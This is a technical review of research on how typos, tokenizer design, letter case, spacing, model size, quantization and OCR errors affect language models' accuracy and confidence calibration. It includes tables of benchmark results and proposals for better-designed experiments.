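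The two studies are compatible. Haller and colleagues read the hidden states of the misspelt statement, while the readout uses those of an answer that the model wrote, usually in correct spelling. In the same test on Llama 3.1 8B, they also asked the model whether a statement was true and read off the probability, which became unreliable faster than the probes did. Hidden states may therefore withstand typos better than the model's output does, though typos still affect them.

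### Is the model confidently solving a different problem?

Yadav and colleagues attribute LLaDA's steady confidence to silent repair, in which the model turns the corrupted text into a coherent problem and solves that instead. On this account, its confidence measures how well the answer fits the repaired problem rather than the one the writer meant.

They tested this by asking the models to write a clean version of each problem they had got wrong, and then solve it. If a model had settled on one mistaken reading, we would expect it to write down that reading and reach the same wrong answer. LLaDA reached the same wrong answer for 27% of its errors, the right answer for 23%, and a different wrong answer for about half. The figures for LLaMA 3 were almost identical, although its average confidence on wrong answers was lower, at 89% compared with LLaDA's 98%.

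This supports the explanation only weakly, but it doesn't clearly refute it either, because a model may read a problem differently when asked to rewrite it. The test also included problems that LLaDA cannot solve even when they are spelt correctly. It failed 44% of the clean problems. If those failures persisted, typos caused only about 30% of its errors on the corrupted problems, and the other errors are not evidence about misreading.

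In a second experiment, Yadav and colleagues shifted the answer's hidden states along the direction that the readout uses. The answer's probability changed by only about 1% over the full range of shifts. The shift did not make the correct answer more likely, and LLaDA's accuracy didn't improve when it wrote new answers under the same shift. Yadav and colleagues take this as confirmation of silent repair. The experiment shows that the readout's direction has a small effect on confidence, but it gives no evidence about which problem the model was solving.

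A better test would use only problems that the model solves when they contain no typos, and only typos whose alternative reading is known in advance. The simplest case is changing "48 pens" to "84 pens", because the tester can work out the answer to both versions. Factual questions could use misspelt names such as "Nigera", which could mean Niger or Nigeria. If silent repair is the cause, the model's wrong answers should match the alternative reading, and the model should be as confident in them as when it is asked that question with correct spelling.

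The test also needs typos like "captial", which have only one sensible reading. A model that repairs the text should rarely get these questions wrong. If it often gets them wrong, and is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, misreading one question as another cannot be the main explanation.

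## Comparing tokenizers, letter case and spacing

A typo changes the tokens a model receives, and how much they change depends on the tokenizer. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The program that builds one starts with single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text, and adds a rule that joins the two. It repeats this until it reaches the planned number of tokens, often 100,000 or more. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare strings remain split into several.

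### From letters to tokens

Suppose a tokenizer has only six joining rules and applies them in order.

| Rule | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | d · o · c · t · o · r | d · o · c · t · r · o |
| c + t | d · o · ct · o · r | d · o · ct · r · o |
| o + r | d · o · ct · or | no change |
| r + o | no change | d · o · ct · ro |
| d + o | do · ct · or | do · ct · ro |
| ct + or | do · ctor | no change |
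| do + ctor | doctor | no change |

The rules are invented, but Llama 3.2's tokenizer gives the same two results. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 tokenizers, including this one.

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do · ct · ro |
| GPT-4o, GPT-2, Aya, Tekken | doctor | doct · ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc · tro |
| Comma | do · ctor | doc · tro |
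| ByT5 | d · o · c · t · o · r | d · o · c · t · r · o |

ByT5 treats each byte of the text as a token and never joins bytes into longer tokens. An English letter is one byte, so the typo only swaps two tokens.

Capital letters are different characters from small ones, so none of the six rules applies to "DOCTOR". Unless a tokenizer has separate rules for capitals, it leaves the word as six separate letters. But common capitalised words get their own tokens. Gemma-2, for example, has separate tokens for "hello", "Hello", and each of these with a space in front. The model has to learn from its training text that all four mean the same thing. TokenMonster, a less common tokenizer, avoids much of this duplication by converting words to lower case and treating "hello" the same with or without the space.

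Most tokenizers split text at spaces before they join any letters, so a stray space blocks every rule that would cross it. With the six rules above, "doc tor" becomes do · c · t · or. A misplaced space can also create misleading words. In Turkish, "gün sayısı" means "number of days", and Llama-3.2 encodes it as two tokens. Moving the space by one letter gives "güns ayısı", which becomes gü · ns · ay · ısı, including "ay", the Turkish word for "month". Doubling a space makes no difference to XGLM or mBERT, because their tokenizers reduce any run of spaces to one.

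A typo can cause a wrong answer even when it doesn't split a word into several tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", six of their 14 models answered incorrectly, although each word has its own token.

### How models partly repair a typo

Models answer many misspelt questions correctly, so they must recover some of the intended words from the fragments. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the model that do this. They gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word defined, in this case "cygnet". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word. "Young", normally one token, became "youneg", which splits into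 two tokens, you · neg.

The typo changes both the letters and the number of tokens. As a control, Tsuji and colleagues therefore made a version with the correct spelling but an unusual split, y · oung, which has as many tokens as the typo. They then scored each neuron, a single unit inside one of the model's layers, by how much more active it was on the typo than on either correctly spelt version:

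$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

Here $s_n$ is the average activity of neuron $n$. Tsuji and colleagues called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons. Gemma 2 had many of them in its early layers, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late layers, and all three families had many in the middle. They suggest that the early and late layers use the neighbouring fragments to repair a word, while the middle layers use the wider context.

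To test whether the models need these neurons, the researchers switched them off in Gemma 2 and compared the result with switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model and text | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, clean | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| 2B, one typo | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| 9B, clean | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| 9B, one typo | 93% | 96% | 90% |
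| 27B, clean | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 27B, one typo | 95% | 94% | 91% |

The typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones. But in all three models, switching them off lowered accuracy on clean text at least as much as on misspelt text. If they mainly repaired typos, accuracy should have fallen mostly on misspelt text. They probably help assemble words in general and are more active when the fragments are unfamiliar. Some may be active because the typo has disrupted them, and Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish these from neurons that help.

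The evidence for specialised attention heads, the components that gather information from other tokens, is weaker. The heads that reacted most to typos spread their attention more widely over the text, but in the two larger models, switching them off did less damage than switching off random heads.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, tracked six kinds of corruption through the layers of GPT-2, using 300 passages from Wikipedia. At each layer, they measured how similar the model's hidden states were for the clean and corrupted versions of a passage. Neighbouring-key typos and random character changes gave the lowest similarity, much lower than shuffling some of the tokens.

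This comparison exaggerates the internal damage from typos. The score compares hidden states at the same position, but a typo that adds a token shifts every later token, so the twentieth tokens of the two versions may belong to different words. Chan and colleagues warn about this problem. Because of it, they copied clean activations into the corrupted run only for corruptions that leave the number of tokens unchanged, which excluded typos. A fairer test would compare the hidden states at the last token of each word.

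Their results also include the negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of perplexity and measures how poorly the model predicts each token. In GPT-2 it rose from 3.92 on clean text to 5.91 when typos changed 5% of the characters and 7.19 at 30%, then fell to 6.96 at 50%. It probably fell because badly corrupted text breaks into shorter tokens, and the next letter is easier to predict than the next word. A measure averaged over tokens can therefore improve even when more of the text is corrupted.

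### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

Ordinary models differ in size and training as well as in their tokenizers, so comparing them cannot isolate the tokenizer's effect. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with the same architecture, about a billion parameters each, on documents in the same order. Tokens that two tokenizers had in common started training with the same internal values. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, which amounted to 100 gigabytes of text with the ByT5 tokenizer and 471 gigabytes with the Gemma-2 tokenizer. Retraining four of the models on equal amounts of text hardly changed their average robustness.

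The test uses 40 very easy questions with four options each, such as "The capital of France is", plus smaller sets on arithmetic and science. Native speakers translated the 40 questions into Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, and prepared altered versions by hand. The noise category contains letters mistyped from neighbouring keys, other typos such as "doctro", missing letters, missing or misplaced spaces, and scanner errors such as a zero in place of the letter O. Other categories cover spelling mistakes, grammar, accents, foreign keyboards and text styles.

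The next table shows what share of its accuracy on clean text each of eight models lost to noise. The last column estimates the remaining accuracy from the two English figures before it.

| Tokenizer | Number of tokens | Clean accuracy, English | Loss, English | Loss, other languages | Accuracy left, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 88% | 10% | 18% | 79% |
| Comma | 64,000 | 95% | 11% | 20% | 85% |
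| XGLM | 256,008 | 95% | 12% | 22% | 84% |
| ByT5 | 259 | 90% | 14% | 18% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 100% | 15% | 24% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 93% | 16% | 19% | 78% |
| Qwen-3 | 151,646 | 95% | 16% | 23% | 80% |
| Aya | 255,029 | 97% | 19% | 25% | 79% |

TokenMonster lost least, and it was also the most robust on average over all categories, losing 17% compared with 22% to 27% for the rest. This is surprising because its vocabulary is small and comes only from English text, but a large vocabulary did not make a tokenizer more robust. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster benefits from encoding a word the same way wherever it appears.

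A model can lose a smaller share of its accuracy to noise than another model and still do worse on noisy text. TokenMonster's model had the lowest clean accuracy in English, and the Llama-3.2 model answered more of the noisy questions correctly. Accuracy on noisy text is therefore a better basis than relative loss for choosing a tokenizer for messy input.

The ranking of the tokenizers is also uncertain. With 40 questions, each is worth 2.5 points. On English typos such as "doctro", TokenMonster and Llama-3.2 both lost 8% and Comma lost 20%, but on neighbouring-key errors Comma lost only 5% and TokenMonster 22%. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama-3.2 version from three random starting points, its loss from English noise ranged from 9% to 14%, a spread about half the gap between the best and worst tokenizers. They report a 9% loss for the original model in that comparison but 15%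 for the same model in their main results. The experiment is good evidence that tokenizers affect robustness, but a difference of a few points is a weak reason to prefer one tokenizer over another.

### Models that read bytes

ByT5 is a byte-level model, so typos don't break words into unfamiliar tokens. Its advantage was in languages other than English. It lost 13% to neighbouring-key errors in Turkish and 11% to scanner errors in Chinese, where the average loss was 24% in both cases. In English, it lost 14%, almost the same as the average of 15%. Byte-level input is also longer, with 4.4 tokens per English word compared with about 1.3 for Llama-3.2.

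Newer byte-level models group bytes into longer units as they process text. Altıntaş and colleagues also tested two of these designs, BLT and Bolmo, using versions that other developers had already trained. BLT-1B lost 6% to noise in English and 23% in other languages, compared with 8% and 18% for Meta's own Llama-3.2-1B. Bolmo-1B lost 23% in English, more than any of the 14 matched models, and Bolmo-7B lost 11%. These models also differ in their training, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of bytes alone. One plausible explanation is that learned grouping works like a tokenizer, and a typo can disrupt the groups.

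Researchers can also convert an ordinary model's token probabilities into byte probabilities without retraining it. Converting the Gemma-2 version this way lowered its average loss over all categories from 26% to 17%, level with TokenMonster. But its clean accuracy in English fell from 98% to 78%, while the relative loss from English noise stayed at 16%, so the converted model was less accurate on both clean and noisy English questions.

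### Training on randomly split words

Another approach keeps the tokenizer but varies its splits during training, so "revolution" is sometimes one token and sometimes re · v · ol · ution. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on letter puzzles, such as finding which of four words ends in "o". After ordinary training, it got 94.0% right with normal tokens and 64.2% with randomly split ones. After training with about one extra split for every two tokens, it got 94.8% right with normal tokens and 94.3% with randomly split ones.

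Giving the model examples in the prompt worked less well than training it. Steger and colleagues put ten solved questions before each new one, splitting the words in these examples either normally or completely at random. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Question set | Normal question, normal examples | Normal question, split examples | Split question, normal examples | Split question, split examples |
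|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter puzzles | 83.9% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 81.7% |
| School science | 78.1% | 77.6% | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| Social situations | 52.4% | 51.4% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Everyday knowledge | 68.3% | 62.3% | 63.0% | 63.8% |

On everyday knowledge, the split examples lowered scores by 6 points with normal questions and raised them by less than 1 point with split ones. Milder forms of random splitting lowered these scores by at most 1.6 points, so the amount of splitting matters.

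All these tests used correctly spelt words. A model that has learned to read y · oung still has to work out that "youneg" means "young", and the earlier comparisons of re-split and misspelt words suggest that the changed letters cause much of the damage. Random splitting is therefore a promising part of making models robust to typos, but it has not been shown to solve the problem.

### When capitals and spaces matter

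The TokSuite results for English range from almost no effect to accuracy not far above guessing.

| Change to the text | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case | 7% | 0% (GPT-4o) | 11% (Llama-3.2, Phi-3, XGLM) |
| Capitals | 14% | −3% (TokenMonster) | 32% (XGLM) |
| Missing spaces | 17% | 12% (Tekken) | 24% (mBERT) |
| Wide letters | 57% | 7% (XGLM) | 73% (Tekken, mBERT) |
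| Letters spaced apart | 64% | 53% (Qwen-3) | 72% (BLOOM) |

Lower-case text is common on the internet, and most models handled it well. People rarely put spaces between the letters of a word, as in "d o c t o r", and doing so prevents the tokenizer from joining the letters.

Wide letters did no harm in the Japanese tests by Mibayashi and Ohshima, but those tests changed only the few Roman letters and digits in the questions, whereas here the whole text changed. XGLM lost so little because its tokenizer first converts wide letters to ordinary ones. Software can do the same for any model, but the conversion also turns "m²" into "m2", so it is not safe for every text.

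Rewriting Chinese questions in pinyin, which spells Chinese in Roman letters, lowered scores by 60% with the spaces intact and by 53% with the spaces removed. The 53% drop is therefore due to the change of script rather than the missing spaces.

Changes in spacing can also lower the accuracy of larger models trained on far more text. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied several word-level changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including typos, split and merged words, extra spaces and the deletion of small words such as "the". The worst of these changes lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on average for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5 and 7.1 to 9.4 for six open models. Taking the worst of several scores exaggerates the typical loss, since one of them will be low by chance.

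The position of spaces matters too. Extra spaces between words were among the three most harmful word-level changes, along with typos and deleted words. These three changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.4 points with it. By contrast, adding more and more spaces around the prompt had little effect on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, while adding quotation marks caused sharper drops.

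### What a comparison of calibration would need

None of these five studies compares confidence with accuracy in its main results. Chan and colleagues come closest, but their log-likelihoods measure how predictable a passage is rather than how sure a model is of an answer. The calibration studies described earlier compare models that differ in much more than their tokenizers. It is therefore still unclear whether some tokenizers make a model's confidence respond better to typos.

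The 14 TokSuite models would be a good place to start comparing confidence across tokenizers, because they already assign a probability to each answer option. But the usual confidence measure, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, would not be fair because it depends on how the tokenizer splits the answer. Suppose two models both give "Canberra" a probability of 0.64. If one encodes it as a single token and the other as two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 each, the first would have a confidence of 0.64 and the second 0.8.

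A better measure is the normalised confidence described earlier for answer letters, but using the probability of each whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. The tester would compute it on clean and misspelt versions of the same questions and compare how much the overconfidence gap grows for each tokenizer. Forty easy questions are too few for this. Several hundred from PIQA or a school science set would be better, since these small models can answer many of them but not nearly all. Each tokenizer would also need several models trained from different random starting points, to separate its effect from chance differences in training.

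The design should include the split control used by Tsuji and colleagues. If $G$ is the overconfidence gap, then $G_{\text{split}} - G_{\text{clean}}$ measures the effect of unfamiliar tokens on correctly spelt text, and $G_{\text{typo}} - G_{\text{split}}$ measures the additional effect of the wrong letters. A large first difference would suggest changing the tokenizer or training with varied splits. If nearly all the increase in the gap came from the second difference, changing the tokenizer would probably improve calibration very little.

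## Comparing model sizes

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A model labelled 8B has about eight billion parameters. Larger models usually answer more questions correctly when the text has no errors, but this doesn't show whether typos reduce their accuracy less, or whether their confidence matches their accuracy better when the text contains typos.

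### Points lost and shares lost

Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, tested twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and concluded that larger models are not consistently more robust. They put typos in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words of multiple-choice questions. The table gives some of their results on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions with four options each. Guessing would score 25%, and the last column gives the share of accuracy above that level that the typos removed.

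| Model | Parameters | Clean | Typos in 50% of words | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Instruct | 1B | 46.0% | 40.5% | 5.5 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8B | 68.0% | 60.9% | 7.1 | 17% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 68.7% | 58.1% | 10.6 | 24% |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 76.9% | 70.1% | 6.8 | 13% |
| Gemma 2, instruction-tuned | 2B | 56.9% | 52.3% | 4.6 | 14% |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 7B | 50.2% | 43.6% | 6.6 | 26% |

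The 8B Llama model lost more percentage points of accuracy than the 1B model, but a smaller share of its accuracy above guessing. The 8B model started 43 points above guessing, while the 1B model started only 21 points above. The 1B model therefore looks more robust if the loss is measured in points, but less robust if it is measured as a share of accuracy above guessing.

Phi-4 did better than Phi-3.5-mini by either measure. Among the instruction-tuned Gemma models, the 7B model did worse than the 2B model, but it belongs to an older generation and was also worse on clean text. The order reversed in the versions without instruction tuning, where the 7B model lost 9% of its accuracy above chance and the 2B model lost 20%. Differences of about a point mean little, because repeating the corruption with other random seeds changed MMLU scores by about half a point to one point.

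Depending on the task, the larger model can also lose more accuracy. On MuSR, a set of reasoning questions about long stories, typos in half the words lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 9.8 points, from 50.1%, and Phi-3.5-mini's by only 0.8 points, from 43.5%. The 1B Llama's accuracy rose from 34.4% to 35.7%, but it did little better than guessing on clean stories, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall.

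A faulty clean score can also make a small model look robust. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 2 2B rose from 7.4% on clean questions to 22.2% with typos in 10% of the words, and Kodavali and Singh count this as resilience. Guessing gives about 10%, so the lower clean score suggests that something went wrong with the clean run, such as a failure to read the model's answers. Between the 10% and 50% typo rates, where the scores look plausible, the model lost accuracy like the others.

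### Larger models from the same family

Comparing sizes within one model family removes some of these differences. *Brittlebench* (Romanou et al., October 2026) makes this comparison. The earlier figures were for the most harmful of several word-level changes, whereas those below are for typos alone, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The typos were much denser than in everyday writing, since each word had a 50% chance of being selected and each character in a selected word had a 50% chance of being changed.

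| Model | Clean | Typos | Points lost | Points lost with worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 9.3 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 57.6% | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 64.7% | 9.3 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 4.3 | |

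Without worked examples, larger models lost less in both families, but the difference was small. Qwen3-32B has eight times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B and lost 1.7 points less.

The pattern disappeared when the models were given worked examples. Qwen3-32B answered only 59.6% of the misspelt questions correctly, compared with 66.0% for the 4B model. Splitting or merging words did not lower its accuracy in the same setting, so the problem was specific to typos, but its cause is unclear.

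Some of the loss in small models may come from the format of their answers. The models had to put their chosen letter inside a tag, and a program read only the tag. When Romanou and colleagues put five quotation marks at each end of the prompt, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B with worked examples fell to 10.7%, far below the score from guessing, so many of its answers must have been unreadable to the program. If typos also made some answers unreadable, the table overstates how badly the model misread the questions.

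Size is also unlikely to help if a model copies the errors in its prompt. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes to the prompt caused accuracy to collapse almost completely because the models copied the errors into their code. One model wrote `i nt(numbe r)`, which has the right logic but will not run.

### Two commercial models from 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the parameter counts of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so these models cannot be included in the comparison by size. Their results do show that a model with a high score on clean text is not necessarily robust to corrupted text. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 lost more than twice as many points as Claude Opus 4.5 and about as many as Qwen3-4B.

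Besides its loss on typos, GPT-5 lost 3.7 points when the questions had extra spaces around punctuation, and 4.6 to 5.7 points when another model reworded them. Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than half a point from the same changes. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it might do better with more. Developers have since replaced both models, so these late-2025 figures may not apply to current systems.

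Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording and formatting of the prompt. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the question and $P$ is the version of the prompt. The first part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second from the model answering the same question correctly in some versions and not in others. A question adds nothing to the second part if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds the most if the model gets it right in half of the versions.

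The second part made up roughly half of the variance for most open models, large and small, and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. It includes every kind of change in the benchmark, such as added quotation marks, so it does not measure the effect of typos alone. Each version also ran only once, and some answers would have changed on a second run of the same prompt. Still, the share was not clearly smaller for the 70B models than for the 8B one, which suggests that size does not make models much less sensitive to surface changes in a prompt.

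### Calibration at different sizes

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) examined seven models, with 0.4 to 27 billion parameters, that choose from a list of answers and return a probability for each option without writing any text. Typos in 20% of the longer content words lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 points, even though the program that added them never changed "not", "no", "never" or "without".

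A comparison of model sizes needs a baseline for each model, as the study's results on clean text show. Two of the models, Tev1-0.8B and Tev1-4B, come from the same developer and belong to the Qwen family.

| Task | 0.8B: accuracy | 0.8B: ECE | 4B: accuracy | 4B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.7% | 0.037 | 93.3% | 0.029 |
| HANS, the same task with misleading sentences | 67.7% | 0.189 | 93.3% | 0.030 |
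| Triage, how urgently a patient needs care | 62.0% | 0.166 | 98.0% | 0.108 |

HANS contains misleading examples such as "If the train was late, Ana missed the meeting", which does not imply that the train was late. The 0.8B model usually labeled such inferences as valid and was overconfident as a result. The 4B model mostly avoided this error, so its better calibration on HANS came with a large gain in accuracy. On e-SNLI, where both models did well, the difference in ECE was within the margin of error.

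Calibration did not keep improving above 4B parameters. Two 9B models had expected calibration errors (ECE) of 0.087 and 0.075 on HANS, and the 27B model had 0.025. On triage, the 4B model was underconfident, so typos could make it look better calibrated, as in the earlier Fable 5 example.

For corrupted text, *DisCal* has the most useful figures by model size. It reports ECE for several models on maths problems, again with 30% of the words changed. The table gives ECE before any correction, with confidence taken from token probabilities.

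| Model | Parameters | SVAMP | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7B | 0.267 | 0.358 | 0.472 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 14B | 0.199 | 0.275 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32B | | | 0.423 |
| GLM-Z1 | 9B | 0.163 | 0.230 | 0.439 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 32B | | | 0.771 |

Among the DeepSeek models, ECE fell as size increased on all three sets. But the 9B GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE than the 14B DeepSeek model on every set, so model family mattered at least as much as this difference in size.

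The two 32B models derive from the same Qwen model, but DeepSeek trained its version on long chains of reasoning. Their ECEs on AIME differ by 0.348, seven times the difference between the 7B and 32B DeepSeek models. Qwen2.5-Instruct had an ECE of 0.771. If it was overconfident throughout, it got at most 22.9% of the problems right, since its confidence can't exceed 100%. Most of these problems were probably too hard for it with or without typos.

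The table is hard to read as evidence about noise, mainly because only the 7B DeepSeek model on GSM8K has a published clean baseline. Its clean ECE was 0.097, so the typos added 0.261. The 14B model's ECE with typos was 0.275, so its clean ECE would have to be 0.014, close to perfect calibration, for the typos to have added as much. Typos therefore probably hurt the larger model somewhat less on GSM8K, but we cannot say by how much. AIME has no clean baseline at all, and a model that fails many clean competition problems with high confidence will have a large ECE even without typos.

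The advantage of size also depends on how we measure confidence. When confidence was measured by agreement among five sampled answers, the 14B DeepSeek model was slightly worse calibrated than the 7B one on GSM8K (ECE of 0.154 vs. 0.141) but better on AIME (0.237 vs. 0.282). When it was measured by the confidence stated after a review of the answer, the 14B model was slightly better on GSM8K but far worse on AIME (0.470 vs. 0.253).

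Larger models also were not clearly better at assigning higher token probability to correct answers than to incorrect ones. On GSM8K, the AUROC of token probability was 0.577 at 7B and 0.588 at 14B, both not far above chance (0.5). On AIME, it was 0.685 at 7B, 0.618 at 14B and 0.671 at 32B.

### Fewer bits per parameter

The memory that a model needs depends on its number of parameters and on how precisely each one is stored. Quantization stores them in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of the usual 16. The total number of bits is

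$$B = K \times P$$

where $K$ is the number of parameters and $P$ the number of bits for each. An 8B model at 4 bits takes up 32 billion bits, less than a 3B model at 16 bits, which takes up 48 billion.

Ayadi and colleagues compared Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, at full precision and quantized to 2 to 8 bits with six methods. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose steadily with the total number of bits, but the AUROC of entropy was highest for mid-sized models at 4 bits and lower for the largest models.

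This does not mean that the largest models are less useful, because AUROC compares a model's right answers with its own wrong ones, and a stronger model makes different mistakes.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with 90% confidence | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong, with 90% confidence | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong, with 30% confidence | 30 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| ECE | 0.12 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.50 |

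The large model has learned the answers to the 30 questions that the small model answered with low confidence. Only the confident mistakes remain, so the large model's AUROC falls to chance even though it is more accurate and better calibrated. Accepting only the small model's confident answers would give 60 right out of 70, or 86%, while accepting every answer from the large model would give 90%. A larger model's lower AUROC can therefore be a side effect of better answers, so it makes sense to report the accuracy of the accepted answers alongside it.

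Ayadi and colleagues also tested robustness with 15 kinds of change to the questions, each at two intensities. Nine were character changes, including swaps, deletions and neighbouring-key errors, but also emoji. The other six changed words, for example by adding slang or translating a word into another language. In the results by kind of change for the 8B Llama model, 4-bit versions had nearly the same accuracy as the full-precision model. Versions made with three of the methods ranked their answers better on the changed questions.

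That is reassuring for anyone who wants to run a compressed 8B model on messy text. But all of these versions have the same number of parameters, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of model size. The peak for mid-sized models was measured on clean questions, and typos could move it in either direction.

### A comparison that isolates size

A direct test would apply the paired design described earlier to models of several sizes from one family, all trained the same way, and use the same measure of confidence for each. The tester should use a prompt format that even the smallest model follows reliably and count unreadable answers separately.

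Models of different sizes will differ in how hard they find the same questions. If a small model gets 60% of a question set right and a large one gets 95%, the large model has few uncertain answers that typos could change. Adding a harder set, on which the large model also gets about 60%, would show whether it resists typos better or just found the first set easier.

Comparing two models takes more questions than testing one. The earlier planning example needed about 670 questions to detect a 5-point change in one model's overconfidence gap. Detecting a 5-point difference between the changes in two models would take about 1,340, because the random variation in both models adds up. The number would be smaller if the same typos tended to mislead both models.

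## Testing on scanned, transcribed and machine-translated text

Much of the damaged text that reaches language models comes from other programs. Scanning software misreads letters, speech recognisers mishear words and translation systems pick the wrong meaning. Some of these errors are much harder to notice than a typo like "captial". If a speaker asks about Australia and the recogniser writes "Austria", the question still looks normal.

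Here, an error is visible if the text alone shows that something has gone wrong, and invisible if the result reads like something a person could have meant. Scanner errors are often visible, while errors in transcripts and translations are mostly invisible. A model could in principle become less confident when its input contains a visible error, but an invisible one gives it little basis for doing so.

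### Scanned text

Optical character recognition (OCR) software finds the letters in an image of a page and picks the most likely character for each shape. It confuses similar shapes, such as "rn" and "m", and splits or joins words where the spacing is unclear. Old books cause additional errors because their printers used a long s, "ſ", which looks like an "f".

In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025), Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues tested six models on about 50,000 questions about historical documents in English, French and German. Each passage had a raw version from OCR software and a corrected version. A language model wrote the questions and answers from the corrected text, so the questions contained no OCR errors. In one passage, a man says the "sense" of his leg was gone. Given the raw version, Gemma-2-27B answered, "The fence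 of his leg is gone."

The passages fall into three noise levels by character error rate, with separate limits for each language.

| Language | Low | Medium | High | Mean word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | under 5.8% | 5.8% to 12.4% | 12.4% or more | 30% |
| French | under 3.6% | 3.6% to 5.6% | 5.6% or more | 19% |
| German | under 24.5% | 24.5% to 27.6% | 27.6% or more | 87% |

The "low" and "high" noise labels only make sense within a language, because the upper limit for "low" noise in German is about twice the point where "high" noise begins in English. Within each language, Gemma's answers moved further from the expected ones as errors became more frequent. Wrong letters did the most harm in English and French, while extra letters did little harm until there were many.

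The next table gives the share of responses that contained the expected answer, averaged over the six models and all noise levels.

| Language | Corrected text | Raw OCR text | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 48.9% | 12.3 |
| French | 53.1% | 42.4% | 10.7 |
| German | 14.7% | 5.4% | 9.3 |

Larger models did not clearly lose less. In English, the 72B Qwen model lost 13.5 points and the 7B model lost 14.1, but the 70B Llama model lost 13.5 and the 8B model lost 12.0.

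Some of these losses come from the scoring. One raw German passage misspells "Bürgermeister Mousson" (Mayor Mousson) as "Bürgermeistet Mousson". A model that copies the name as it appears has found the right man, but its response doesn't contain the expected string. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts, fell by only 2% to 9% in English and 1% to 2% in French. It is too lenient to measure accuracy, so the true loss probably lies between its figures and those from string matching.

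Before measuring confidence, a tester has to decide whether a copied misspelling counts as wrong, because each one that does adds to the overconfidence gap. "Bürgermeistet" is probably good enough for a historian's question, but one wrong digit makes an account number on an invoice useless. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds a rule that when a model fills in an unreadable value from context, even a plausible guess does not count as a correct reading of the page.

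Correcting the text first did not reliably help. Piryani and colleagues had Gemma rewrite the raw passages before answering 500 questions in each language. In English, exact matches with the expected answer rose from 9.0% to 12.2%, but the share of responses containing that answer fell from 45.6% to 42.8%. That share also fell in French, from 41.4% to 29.6%, and in German, from 5.6% to 3.4%. Rewriting may also hide errors. If a model replaces a garbled name with a different, correctly spelt one, the rewritten passage given to the answering model contains no sign of the error.

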